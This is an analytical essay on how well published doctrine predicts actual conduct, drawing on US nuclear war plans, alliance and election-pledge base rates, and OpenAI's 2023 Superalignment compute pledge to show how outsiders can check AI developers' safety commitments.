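# How well published doctrine predicts what AI developers and states do

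## Declared policy, operational plans and the archives that compare them

In the early 1970s President Richard Nixon said publicly several times that he wanted a range of nuclear options, so that the United States could respond "at levels appropriate to the provocation". But the smallest attack in the secret American war plan then used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, a secret government review from 1973.

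Nixon's statements are an example of declared policy (also called declaratory policy), which is what a government or company publicly says it will do. The war plan is an operational plan, a term that covers the internal plans, orders and budgets that govern what an organisation is set up to do. People who forecast AI see a great deal of declared policy and very little of the planning behind it. AI companies publish policies on the dangers they test for, governments publish AI strategies, and the leaders of both give speeches. It is hard to tell from these statements alone how far to believe them. Military doctrine is one of the few fields where historians have been able to do an archival check, which compares old public statements with internal records and testimony that came out decades later.

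### Two meanings of "policy"

Paul Nitze, who had directed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff under President Harry Truman, gave the distinction its usual form in a January 1956 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that "policy" in the action sense means the guidelines that will in fact govern what a country does in various contingencies, while in the declaratory sense it means statements made for political or psychological effect.

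Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had made the statement at issue two years earlier, on 12 January 1954, when he announced that the United States would rely on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", the doctrine of massive retaliation. Nitze was in the audience. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior* (Cornell University Press), he thought a blanket nuclear threat was not believable, since a near monopoly of usable atomic bombs had not stopped Stalin from approving the attack on South Korea in 1950.

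Internal policy was closer to Dulles's public threat than a sceptic would probably have guessed. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1956), an internal paper from two months after Nitze's article, made it American policy to use nuclear weapons in general war and also in "military operations short of general war", if the president authorised it.

The glossary in Bloomsbury's textbook *American Foreign Policy* draws a simpler distinction between declaratory policy, which is what a government says, and action policy, which is what it does. Nitze compared statements with the guidelines for action rather than with the action itself. For nuclear weapons after 1945, only Nitze's version can be checked, because nobody ever carried out the plans.

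Officials were open with one another about the purpose of public statements. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Council Report*, a Cold War strategy paper, told departments to settle a policy first and then present it publicly "in a manner that will best advance U.S. objectives". A statement produced this way can be true even though officials chose it for its effect.

Later officials divided the action side further. The 1973 review has four elements of nuclear policy:

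- Declaratory policy is how the government describes its policy to the public, allies and adversaries.
- Acquisition policy is the set of criteria for developing and buying future weapons.
- Employment policy is how planners target the weapons they already have and would use them in a war.
- Deployment policy is where the forces and warheads go, especially overseas.

Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) uses the same four levels and credits them to a 1977 Carter administration review, though the 1973 text already has them. The division is useful because the levels can differ from one another as well as from the public statements. Under Truman, the war plans called for an early atomic air offensive against the Soviet Union. But Truman kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, and a standard 1948 bomb took a crew of 39 more than two days to assemble. Until July 1952 he did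 not let the military store even the non-nuclear parts abroad. Anyone relying only on the war plan in 1949 would have overestimated how fast the United States could strike.

People can also be wrong about what a government has declared. In 1973 the popular view was that American missiles threatened Soviet cities and industry. Administration statements did not identify the targets, and the plan was aimed mainly at Soviet military forces. An outsider who took the popular view as declared policy and compared it with the plan would have found a gap caused partly by the public's misunderstanding.

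Current U.S. nuclear planning has several steps at which operational plans can diverge from declared policy. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* describes a public posture review in 2022, then new presidential guidance that built on it, with military guidance and updated plans still to come.

### What the records show and how they mislead

Officials write internal papers to settle arguments and give orders, so they have less reason to shape them for a foreign audience. Archives can also reveal policies that had no public counterpart. On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, General Andrew Goodpaster showed him a book of standing authorisations to use atomic weapons, given in advance so that a surprise attack would not catch the country unprepared. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture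 during the Cold War*, notes that these arrangements stayed highly secret for many years.

The trouble with archives is that the government whose honesty is in question usually decides which papers to release. Burr picked 27 documents from a large declassified record and warns that some highly important documents remain classified. Even the Office of the Historian's copy of the 1973 review lacks its introduction.

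The people who wrote it were also arguing for a new policy. In *National Security Study Memorandum 169* (1973), the National Security Council had asked for alternatives to the existing one. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), the work of John Foster's panel became the basis of Nixon's new nuclear directive in 1974. People who want a new plan have some incentive to make the old one look crude. The figure of 2,500 warheads seems reliable, since the document's readers could check it. The judgement that existing options were unlikely to meet a president's needs in a crisis is weaker evidence.

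Captured documents partly avoid this problem. When the Allies seized the German government's files in 1945, that government could no longer choose what historians would see. But the captors then made their own selection, and prosecutors at Nuremberg looked for pages that would help them convict. The surviving record is also uneven, because officials who expect defeat burn documents.

Interviews can recover information that nobody wrote down. Njolstad interviewed the former defence secretary James Schlesinger and the retired general William Odom in 1993, when much of the paper record was still closed. But memory is faulty and tends to favour the speaker. Nitze served on the Gaither Committee, which warned in 1957 that a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground. President Dwight Eisenhower showed little enthusiasm when the committee briefed him. Nitze later said that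 the administration went on to fix the problems the committee had foreseen, and took this as proof that his criticism had worked. The bombers did become safer, but his word alone can't establish that he was the reason. He also remarked that people in a government job see roughly one level above and one level below their own, so even an honest and accurate witness may never have known the plan.

Plans can mislead even when they are real, secret and approved. According to Burr, TROJAN, the American war plan in effect in early 1949, assigned 133 atomic bombs to 75 Soviet cities, but Njolstad puts the whole stockpile at the end of 1948 at about 100. Truman had refused to tell the planners how many bombs there were. Military staffs also write plans for wars that nobody expects or wants, and a historian who finds one in an archive may mistake it for an intention.

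A plan also doesn't show what a leader would have ordered. In July 1948 Truman told defence officials that the atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. In September his National Security Council approved a policy that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly but left the decision to the president. Both records are authentic, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of Truman.

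### Five sources of a gap

When conduct or plans fail to match a declaration, the obvious explanation is lying. It is one of at least five.

- Deliberate deception: Nixon said in April 1970 that the United States had respected Cambodia's neutrality, after more than a year of secret American bombing there.
- One text written for several audiences: Dulles's 1954 speech threatened Moscow, promised American taxpayers "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost" and attacked the previous administration.
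- An organisation that does not carry out its leaders' policy: the military staff in Nebraska who prepared the nuclear war plan worked without reference to guidance from Presidents Carter and Reagan, as Burr describes.
- A change of mind: Jimmy Carter campaigned in 1976 on cutting defence spending by $5–7 billion and was soon calling for a 3% increase every year, as Njolstad notes.
- A promise whose condition never arose: Truman and his advisers stressed that they might answer a major Soviet attack with nuclear weapons, and no such attack came.

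The last of these is an untested commitment, which the speaker has neither kept nor broken. It is not strictly a gap, but it belongs on the list because people who trust the speaker can easily mistake it for a kept promise, and people who don't can easily mistake it for an empty one.

The cause of a gap between words and actions matters for a forecast. If Carter changed his mind about spending, that is a reason to discount old pledges, including sincere ones. If planners in Nebraska ignored the president, the reliability of the next announcement depends on who has to carry it out and whether anyone checks. Only deception is a reason to distrust the speaker. These causes often look the same from outside. Public budgets show Carter's reversal, but they would look the same if he had never meant the pledge. Internal records help most here because they can show what a speaker knew and intended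 at the time.

Texts for several audiences are also awkward because it may be unclear what they declared. Dulles's own colleagues offered interpretations of his speech, but *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (Teaching American History) sets them aside and assumes that Dulles "meant precisely what he said". That is a sensible start, but it does not settle which reading the war planners were using.

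The war plan seems to have lacked the flexible options Nixon described because planners had no order to produce them, rather than because he was lying. The 1973 working group found that the planning system could in principle produce small attack options, but that no national policy gave planners objectives for them. The new directive followed in 1974. Even then, by Burr's account, civilian officials in the Pentagon gained some control over the planning only in the mid-1980s. Someone relying on Nixon's statements around 1971 would have correctly predicted the direction of presidential policy but been badly wrong about what the war plan would soon contain.

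### The AI counterparts

The central document for an AI company is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. Many of these commitments are conditional, so a good number are untested at any given time.

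System cards and risk reports deal mainly with the present. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests, the results and the safeguards. A risk report gives the developer's assessment of how much harm its models could do and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. These are also declarations, because the company decides what goes in, but an outsider with access to the model can sometimes repeat a test, which isn't possible with a promise about the future. A government's AI strategy is closer to a safety framework because it sets out what the government intends to fund, build, regulate or restrict.

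The four levels of nuclear policy carry over to an AI developer roughly as follows.

| Level | Nuclear forces | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Declaratory | Speeches and published doctrine | Safety frameworks, speeches, testimony |
| Acquisition | Which weapons to develop and buy | Which models to train, how much computing power to buy |
| Deployment | Where forces and warheads go | Which models to release, and to whom, including the company's own staff |
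| Employment | What to strike and when | What staff actually do when a test result crosses a threshold |

### Where the analogy is weak

A government that misleads an adversary about its war plans may be doing its job, and the adversary cannot sue. An AI company addresses customers who can leave and investors who can sue over false statements, and a court can order it to hand over internal documents, so it is probably less free to make false statements without consequence. The same pressures give its lawyers a reason to prefer commitments worded vaguely enough to be hard to break. Its published policies therefore probably contain fewer outright lies than military doctrine but more vague statements.

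AI developers' published frameworks also change much faster than nuclear targeting policy did. The targeting policy in force in 1973 dated from the early 1960s, and Njolstad found every indication that the presidential directive on nuclear targeting went without an update from 1981 to 1993. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Changes of mind therefore account for more of the problem with AI developers, and anyone checking a company's conduct has to use the version in force at the time.

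The United States has rules for declassifying old papers, but a 1949 assessment of TROJAN was first published only in 2020, by Burr. Private companies have no comparable duty to open their files, so outsiders mostly depend on lawsuits, leaks and whatever access a company grants. A forecast about the next two years can't be fully checked against archives until long after those years have passed.

Conduct is easier to observe in AI development than in nuclear strategy. The war that the nuclear plans were for never happened, but AI developers release new models every few months, and with each release observers can compare some of what the developers promised with what they did.

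## Turning a declaration into a testable prediction

Before comparing a promise with someone's conduct, an outsider has to decide exactly what that person promised, and this decision can change the result a great deal. The political scientist Alan Ned Sabrosky counted how often states joined their allies' wars over about 150 years. *Do alliances work?*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, reports that allies fought alongside each other 27% of the time, stayed out of the war 61% of the time, and fought on the opposite side 12% of the time.

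Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what states did with the terms of the alliance treaties they had signed. Many treaties applied only to a conflict with a particular state or in a particular region, and many did not require anyone to fight. Judged by those terms, alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time. In many apparent betrayals, then, states had never promised to do what they declined to do.

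### Seven questions about a statement

Coding a statement means splitting it into parts that a second person could check independently. Coding is best done before looking at the speaker's conduct, because a coder who already knows the outcome will tend to find a reading that fits it. Seven questions are enough to code most statements, and treaties and election manifestos show why these questions matter.

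1. Who has to act, and for whom? Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives the example of the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had treaty commitments to defend both countries, so keeping one promise would have meant breaking the other.
2. What do they have to do? Almost all American bilateral defence treaties only require each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". They don't specify how soon, how, or on what scale.
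3. Under which condition? The treaty behind the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization obliged the United States to respond only to communist aggression, so India's war with Pakistan in 1971 did not trigger it. But the United States also had a separate 1959 agreement with Pakistan, which Storm thinks did apply. A coder who had stopped at the better-known treaty would have got the wrong answer.
4. By when? Nobody can break an open-ended promise on any particular day. The coder has to choose a date and say so, or leave the promise out.
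5. On whose authority? In a study of election pledges, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, found that parties governing alone were the most likely to keep their promises. A party in a coalition may be sincere and still lack the votes in cabinet. The equivalent question for a company is whether the person making the promise controls the budget for it.
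6. What is the exit clause? If a company can amend a policy whenever it likes, the policy is closer to a description of its current plans than to a commitment.
7. What would the speaker have done anyway? Opposition parties also see some of their pledges come true, partly because any government would have enacted the uncontentious ones, as Thomson and colleagues noted in a 2016 draft of their article. A forecaster can still count on such a promise, but learns very little about the speaker when it comes true.

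The answers should then fit into one sentence with a date, a quantity and a source for checking the outcome. If they don't, the statement probably isn't testable yet. Similarly, Thomson and colleagues counted a campaign commitment as a pledge only if it was detailed enough for researchers to test whether the party had fulfilled it.

### Five outcomes

Once the terms are fixed, a promise can have one of five codes.

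- Kept: the condition arose, and the speaker did what the text required by the deadline.
- Broken: the condition arose and the speaker did not do it, or did something that made it impossible.
- Revised before the test: the speaker changed or withdrew the promise before the condition arose or the deadline came.
- Untested: the condition has not arisen, or the deadline is still ahead.
- Impossible to tell from outside: the time to perform has come, but the public evidence fits both keeping and breaking the promise.

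We may learn with time whether an untested promise is kept, but a promise that is impossible to judge from outside needs new evidence, such as a leak, a court exhibit or an audit. Each code also needs a date, because a promise can be untested one year and broken the next.

A company that announces it is dropping a commitment is much more honest than one that quietly breaks it, but the difference hardly matters for predicting conduct. If a developer promises a safeguard in 2024 and withdraws the promise in 2025, the safeguard probably won't be there in 2026. A forecaster should therefore ask separately whether the speaker will follow the text while it is in force and whether the promised conduct will happen. The forecaster should also record whether the speaker announced any revision.

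Partial performance is hard to code. Thomson and colleagues report the share of pledges that parties kept "at least partially", which gives higher figures than counting only full performance. The standard alliance studies are stricter and count a defence pact as violated unless the ally entered the war. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), whose data Storm re-examines, set the threshold for taking part at 100 battle deaths or 1,000 troops. American military measures during the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis fell below it, so the case counts as a violation by the United States. Storm suggests measuring degrees of support, which is more accurate but leaves more to the coder's judgement. Either rule is acceptable if the coder chooses it in advance.

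### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new group, the Superalignment team, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. Compute here means the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and every team in an AI company wants more of it.

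Some of the seven questions are easy to answer. The company itself has to act, and the four years end in July 2027. The promise has no condition and no exit clause, although the company warned in the announcement that research priorities would "evolve substantially".

The amount of compute pledged is harder to determine. "Secured to date" seems to fix the base at what OpenAI had in July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge was for 20, which would be only 2% of the total if the company had 1,000 units four years later. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", so someone who read only that version could have expected 200 units. It is also unclear what counts as secured, since a company may have contracts for chips that arrive years later.

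OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement who would receive the compute. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. So the compute could have gone to the Superalignment team or to any group at OpenAI working on the problem.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But neither of them seems to have controlled the compute allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

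What OpenAI would have done anyway is not publicly known. It already had an alignment team, and most of that team moved to the new one. The announcement doesn't give the old team's compute budget, so an outsider can't work out how much of the 20% was new.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received the promised compute. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it got far less through the regular quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets.

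One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The code depends heavily on which reading an outsider chooses.

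| Reading of the pledge | Share of July 2023 compute due in the first year | Code after the team closed in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year, to the team | 20% | Broken |
| 20% in total, in equal yearly parts, to the team | 5% | Impossible to tell from Kahn's evidence; probably broken if the 1–2% figure is right |
| 20% in total, mostly in the fourth year, to the team | 1–2% | Untested until OpenAI disbanded the team, then broken |
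| 20% in total, to alignment work anywhere in OpenAI | No fixed amount | Untested until July 2027 |

The 1–2% figure is not decisive, because the team could have received that little in its first year if most of the compute was due in the fourth. It is also unclear which total the percentage refers to. If it refers to OpenAI's total compute at the time, and that total had tripled since July 2023, then 1–2% would be 3–6% of the July 2023 total. The team might then have been getting roughly the 5% a year that one reading requires.

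Kahn's evidence that the team never got near 20% is fairly good. Six people agreed on this, though all were anonymous and some may have had grievances. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the six sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The other said that the problem had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so the account lacks the company's reading of the promise.

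Leike's complaint also counts against the most generous reading of the team's share, which is that OpenAI and the team both understood that most of the compute would arrive in the fourth year. If they had, Leike, who co-led the team, would have had less reason to complain after ten months. But he might have complained anyway, because the team needed the chips sooner for its work.

The label "revised before the test" would fit if OpenAI had publicly changed the pledge, but Kahn reports no such change. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said after the resignations that it had folded the team's researchers into its broader research arm. The pledge can therefore still be read as letting any team use the compute, in which case OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfill it. After that, the right label will probably be "impossible to tell from outside",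 unless OpenAI publishes how much compute it had in 2023 and how much of its later compute use counted as alignment research.

The best single code is probably "broken", because OpenAI announced the figure in the same paragraph as the team and most readers would have connected the two. Contract lawyers often read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, and that is a reasonable rule for judging a speaker too. But for predicting what a speaker will do, it is safer to assume the least demanding reading the words allow. In July 2023, an outsider using that reading would have expected a small share for the team at first and no public accounting.

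The same outsider could have written a better question than "Will OpenAI keep its pledge?", such as "By July 2024, will a leader of the team say publicly that it has the compute OpenAI promised?" Such a statement is only a proxy for whether OpenAI kept its promise, but the question would have had an answer within a year.

### Choosing a base rate

A base rate is how often statements of a given kind have been followed by the promised conduct. A forecaster can use it as a starting probability and adjust it with evidence about the particular speaker, a process called Bayesian updating. The hard part is deciding which kind a new statement is, and the published rates for different kinds differ widely.

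Alliance promises have had the most careful study. Researchers start with a list of wars and look up which of the states involved had alliances at the time. For each alliance, they check whether the war met the treaty's conditions and, if so, whether the ally did what it had promised. Each pairing of an alliance with a war that triggered it is a separate case, so one war can appear several times. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) updates the data and tries several coding rules.

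| Study | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliance types | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About two hundred years | About two-thirds |

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used much the same method as Leeds and colleagues, so most of the drop comes from adding the years after 1945. Storm counts 59 cases in which war tested a defence pact before 1945 and 43 from then until 2003. Storm also cites a figure of 13.95% honoured without saying which years it covers, but it matches 6 of the 43 later cases. The overall rate of 41.18% is 42 of 102 cases, which leaves 36 of 59, or 61%, for the earlier period. States therefore seem to have honoured about six in ten defence pacts before 1945 and about one in seven afterwards.

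The later figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but they attribute the result for those alliances to a few closely related cases. If one war triggers a treaty with many members and few of them join the war, that single event can add several violations to the count. The list also leaves out the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

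Election pledges have a better record. Thomson and colleagues followed over 20,000 of them from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, using common definitions of a pledge and of fulfilment. Parties that went on to govern at least partly kept a clear majority of their pledges, and in some cases well over 80%. In the United States, the president's party averaged over 60%. The public expects much worse, according to a survey cited in the study's 2016 draft. In 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

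Corporate emissions targets are closer to what AI companies promise, because firms set them voluntarily and usually years ahead. Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,000 firms with targets due in 2020 and found that many had dropped them without an announcement. An outsider who looked only at firms that reported a result would have missed these cases. Suppose 50 out of 100 firms report success, 10 report failure and 40 stop mentioning the target. The success rate is 83% among the firms that reported a result and 50% among all 100. A forecaster should start from a list of promises compiled when the firms made them.

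### Why the rates differ

Speakers choose which promises to make, and easy ones are more attractive. Parties that expect obstacles may make more modest pledges, as Thomson and colleagues point out, and some pledges only commit a party to leaving things as they are. Similarly, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds cites formal models in which forming an alliance requires sacrifices, so the leaders who form one mostly intend to keep it. A high rate of kept promises may therefore come from cautious promising, and applying that rate to an unusually ambitious pledge, such as giving away a fifth of a company's scarcest resource, would be a mistake.

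Wars are also a biased test of alliances, because aggressors prefer to attack countries whose allies look unlikely to come. Suppose that out of 100 alliances, 80 are strong, with a 90% chance that the allies would fight, and 20 are weak, with a 20% chance. If all 100 were challenged, the allies would fight in about 76 cases. Now suppose that aggressors challenge only 5% of the strong alliances and half of the weak ones. That produces 4 tests of strong alliances and 10 of weak ones, and the allies fight in about 5.6 of the 14, or 40%. A historian who counted only the wars would conclude that alliances usually fail, even though the allies would have fought in most of the 100.

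By Storm's count, wars tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period. If states honoured about 14% of the tested commitments and nobody knows whether they would have honoured the other 81% of alliances, true reliability could be anywhere from about 3% to 84%. This range is rough because some alliances faced more than one test, but it shows how little the headline figure establishes. Storm also argues that an alliance that deters every attack should count as reliable. That is sometimes right, but an alliance can also go untested because nobody wanted to attack its members.

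When an AI developer promises to act if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself, so it has some influence over whether the condition is judged to be met. An outsider therefore has reason to record commitments whose conditions haven't been met separately, counting them as neither kept nor broken.

Evidence from alliances gives mixed support for choosing a base rate by the type of speaker, such as democracies or companies with a reputation for caution. Leeds found that non-democratic states and major powers were more likely to violate treaties. But *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, which summarises newer research for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, attributes reliability to the strategic situation and opportunities to renege, rather than to domestic institutions.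 Leeds also found that changes in a state's power or in how it made policy after signing strongly predicted a broken promise. OpenAI's pledge fits that pattern to some extent. Four months after the announcement, the company had a fight over who ran it, and Kahn's sources said that the team then lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute.

Among these groups, the emissions targets would have been a forecaster's closest match to that pledge in July 2023, since they were also voluntary, several years long and easy to drop quietly. Alliance promises are a poor match because the pledge had no triggering condition. Election pledges are somewhat better, but a governing party's opponents and journalists can see whether a law passed, while nobody outside OpenAI could see its compute budget. Promises by other AI developers, such as the voluntary commitments several made to the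 White House in 2023, would be closer still, but in July 2023 there was no record yet of how often developers kept them.

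## American nuclear doctrine against the American war plans

The American government, unlike AI developers in 2023, has a long record of declarations that historians can check. Between 1954 and the early 1970s its officials announced massive retaliation, then flexible response, then assured destruction, and throughout they presented nuclear weapons mainly as a means of retaliation. From 1961 the main plan behind these statements was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which combined Air Force and Navy nuclear targets in one schedule. The government has never declassified any version of it, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group at George Washington University, so historians work from staff reviews, briefings and the planners' official histories.

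### Massive retaliation

When Dulles announced in January 1954 that the United States would rely on its capacity to retaliate instantly, he was describing a policy Eisenhower had already approved in secret. Under NSC 162/2, a National Security Council paper from October 1953, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" if fighting broke out. The 1956 policy paper kept that position.

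The military plans matched the scale of retaliation threatened in the speech. In the mid-1950s General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force's bomber organisation, Strategic Air Command, described a plan for immediate attacks on 954 targets. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62, named after the fiscal year) took effect in April 1961. Eisenhower had approved it despite his dismay at its destructiveness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the full force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half the population, and about 104 million in China. Wyrick (2016) concludes in *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine* that SIOP-62 essentially embodied massive retaliation.

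The plan had 1,043 aim points, 706 in the Soviet Union and 337 in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. One aim point could cover several nearby installations, such as an air base and a factory. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) takes these figures from a 2009 release that was added to the original account. Earlier declassified documents had suggested around 1,700 aim points, so even archival figures can change substantially as more documents are released.

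SIOP-62 also had 16 options, but they differed mainly in how much warning the United States had. Option 1 was to immediately launch the bombers and missiles already on alert, and option 16 assumed 28 hours in which to launch everything. The alert force alone had over 1,700 weapons, so a president who wanted a small attack would have had no suitable option.

For a general war, the war plan closely matched the declared doctrine. Dulles had implied that local aggression might also bring nuclear retaliation, and internal policy allowed it, but Eisenhower let the French lose at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam less than four months after the speech and never used a nuclear weapon in his remaining years in office. An outsider could have relied on massive retaliation to predict the war plan, but not what the president would do in a crisis.

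Dulles himself seems to have known little about the plan. He once disputed a statement that megaton strikes on the Soviet Union would cause tremendous destruction, and his adviser on atomic energy, Gerard Smith, couldn't correct him because others in the room lacked the security clearance. Burr recounts that Dulles learned only at a later briefing that Russian casualties would be in the tens of millions. Outsiders could learn more from the budget than from Dulles. Strategic Air Command received the largest share of many Cold War defence budgets, as Wyrick notes, and LeMay wanted to spend nothing on preparing for a long war.

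### Flexible response

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, John F. Kennedy built up conventional forces in Europe in order, he said, "to have a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action" (quoted in American Foreign Relations, *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned*). In May 1962 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told NATO ministers at a closed meeting in Athens that the United States would fight a "controlled and flexible" nuclear war if deterrence failed, and that the alliance should strengthen its conventional forces. He gave a public version at the University of Michigan the next month.

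The war plan changed with SIOP-63, which took effect on 1 August 1962 and sorted targets into three tasks. Alpha covered nuclear forces and Bravo covered other military forces, both outside cities. Charlie covered cities and industry, along with the military targets in them. The planners combined these tasks into five attack options, and a president could also withhold strikes on particular countries. By the official history's count, as many as 4,000 courses of action were possible.

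But all of the options were enormous. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the size of each main option in 1971.

| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | Alpha and Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha and Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
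| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |

According to other documents, the smallest option involved about 1,750 weapons in 1969 and 2,500 in 1973. It isn't clear why the number rose and then fell, but the Soviet leadership would have had trouble recognising an attack of any of these sizes as limited.

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. They were startled, partly because they couldn't imagine using any of the options in a real crisis. That July Kissinger asked the Pentagon how well American forces could respond to a Soviet attack that was less than all-out. The study concluded that American command centres were too vulnerable to run a limited nuclear war. By July 1970 Kissinger was calling the SIOP a "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little interest in ordering another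 study.

The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, commissioned one anyway a few weeks later, and in early 1972 he set up a panel under John Foster to rethink the plans. Nixon signed a directive for limited options on 17 January 1974, almost five years after his first briefing. James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, turned it into guidance for the military in April. The guidance described large attacks in detail but limited ones only in general terms. The new plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976 and contained no limited strikes.

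Accounts differ on how long the gap lasted. In 2007 Burr wrote that limited options became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s. By 2020 he was drawing on the recollections of Frank Miller, a Pentagon official. Miller recalled that his team got access to the targeting data in the mid-1980s and found that the planners had not created any limited options. If Miller is right, the war plan still had no limited options more than twenty years after McNamara described a controlled nuclear war.

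Outsiders had some evidence of this at the time. In his first foreign policy report to Congress, in February 1970, Nixon asked whether a president should be "left with the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". This was a bit unfair to the SIOP, which had options that avoided cities, but a president was saying publicly, almost eight years after the Athens speech, that he lacked the choices McNamara had described. A reader who took the question literally would have correctly predicted that the plan lacked small options, but would have been wrong about its targets.

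In early 1974 outsiders could easily have made the opposite mistake and assumed that the war plans had already changed. Schlesinger told the press about the new targeting policy before Nixon had signed the directive, and commentators in Washington and Moscow were soon debating the "Schlesinger Doctrine". The directive only ordered planning to begin. General Weinel of the Joint Staff had told Kissinger the previous August that expanding the options would take up to two years, and even that was optimistic.

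### Where the guidance was lost

Under the formal procedure, the president signed a directive, which the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs turned into targeting guidance. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, at an air base near Omaha, Nebraska, then chose the aim points, assigned weapons to them and wrote a timing sheet for each bomber and missile so that American weapons wouldn't destroy one another. The head of Strategic Air Command directed this staff, and most of its planners came from his command.

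Guidance could lose its effect at every step. Nixon signed the 1974 directive while he was fighting for his political survival, and Burr doubts that he had much interest in the follow-up. The guidance often set minimums, and the planners exceeded them. For SIOP-62, the Joint Chiefs required at least a 75% chance that weapons would reach their targets, but the planners averaged 85%, which took more weapons. They also put every weapon the services gave them into the plan, and nobody at the Defense Department had the authority to decide how many the plan needed.

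The Army, the Navy and the White House science adviser complained that SIOP-62 was far too destructive, but the planning staff's director, General Thomas Power, decided to carry on as before. The Joint Chiefs then issued new guidance, which led to the five options of SIOP-63. Objections from outside the planning staff therefore had some effect, but mainly on the number of options. For nuclear sites, the new guidance still required a 90% chance of severe damage, which meant several weapons for each aim point. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area.

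Civilian leaders also lacked information about the plan. Kissinger flew to Nebraska in March 1970 to learn more about it, and the head of Strategic Air Command reported afterwards that his officers had "deliberately" not discussed certain aspects. In July 1980 President Carter signed a directive that called for options to spare cities. The resulting plans included such options, but the strikes in them would still have destroyed the cities, and the civilians who had asked for the change took years to find out.

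Bureaucratic self-interest explains part of this. Admiral Roy Johnson, the planning staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, said later that overkill had built up Strategic Air Command's prestige and created the need for a larger budget. Johnson was a Navy officer describing a rival service, but Wyrick, an Air Force missile officer, also blames the command's isolation and its interest in getting more resources.

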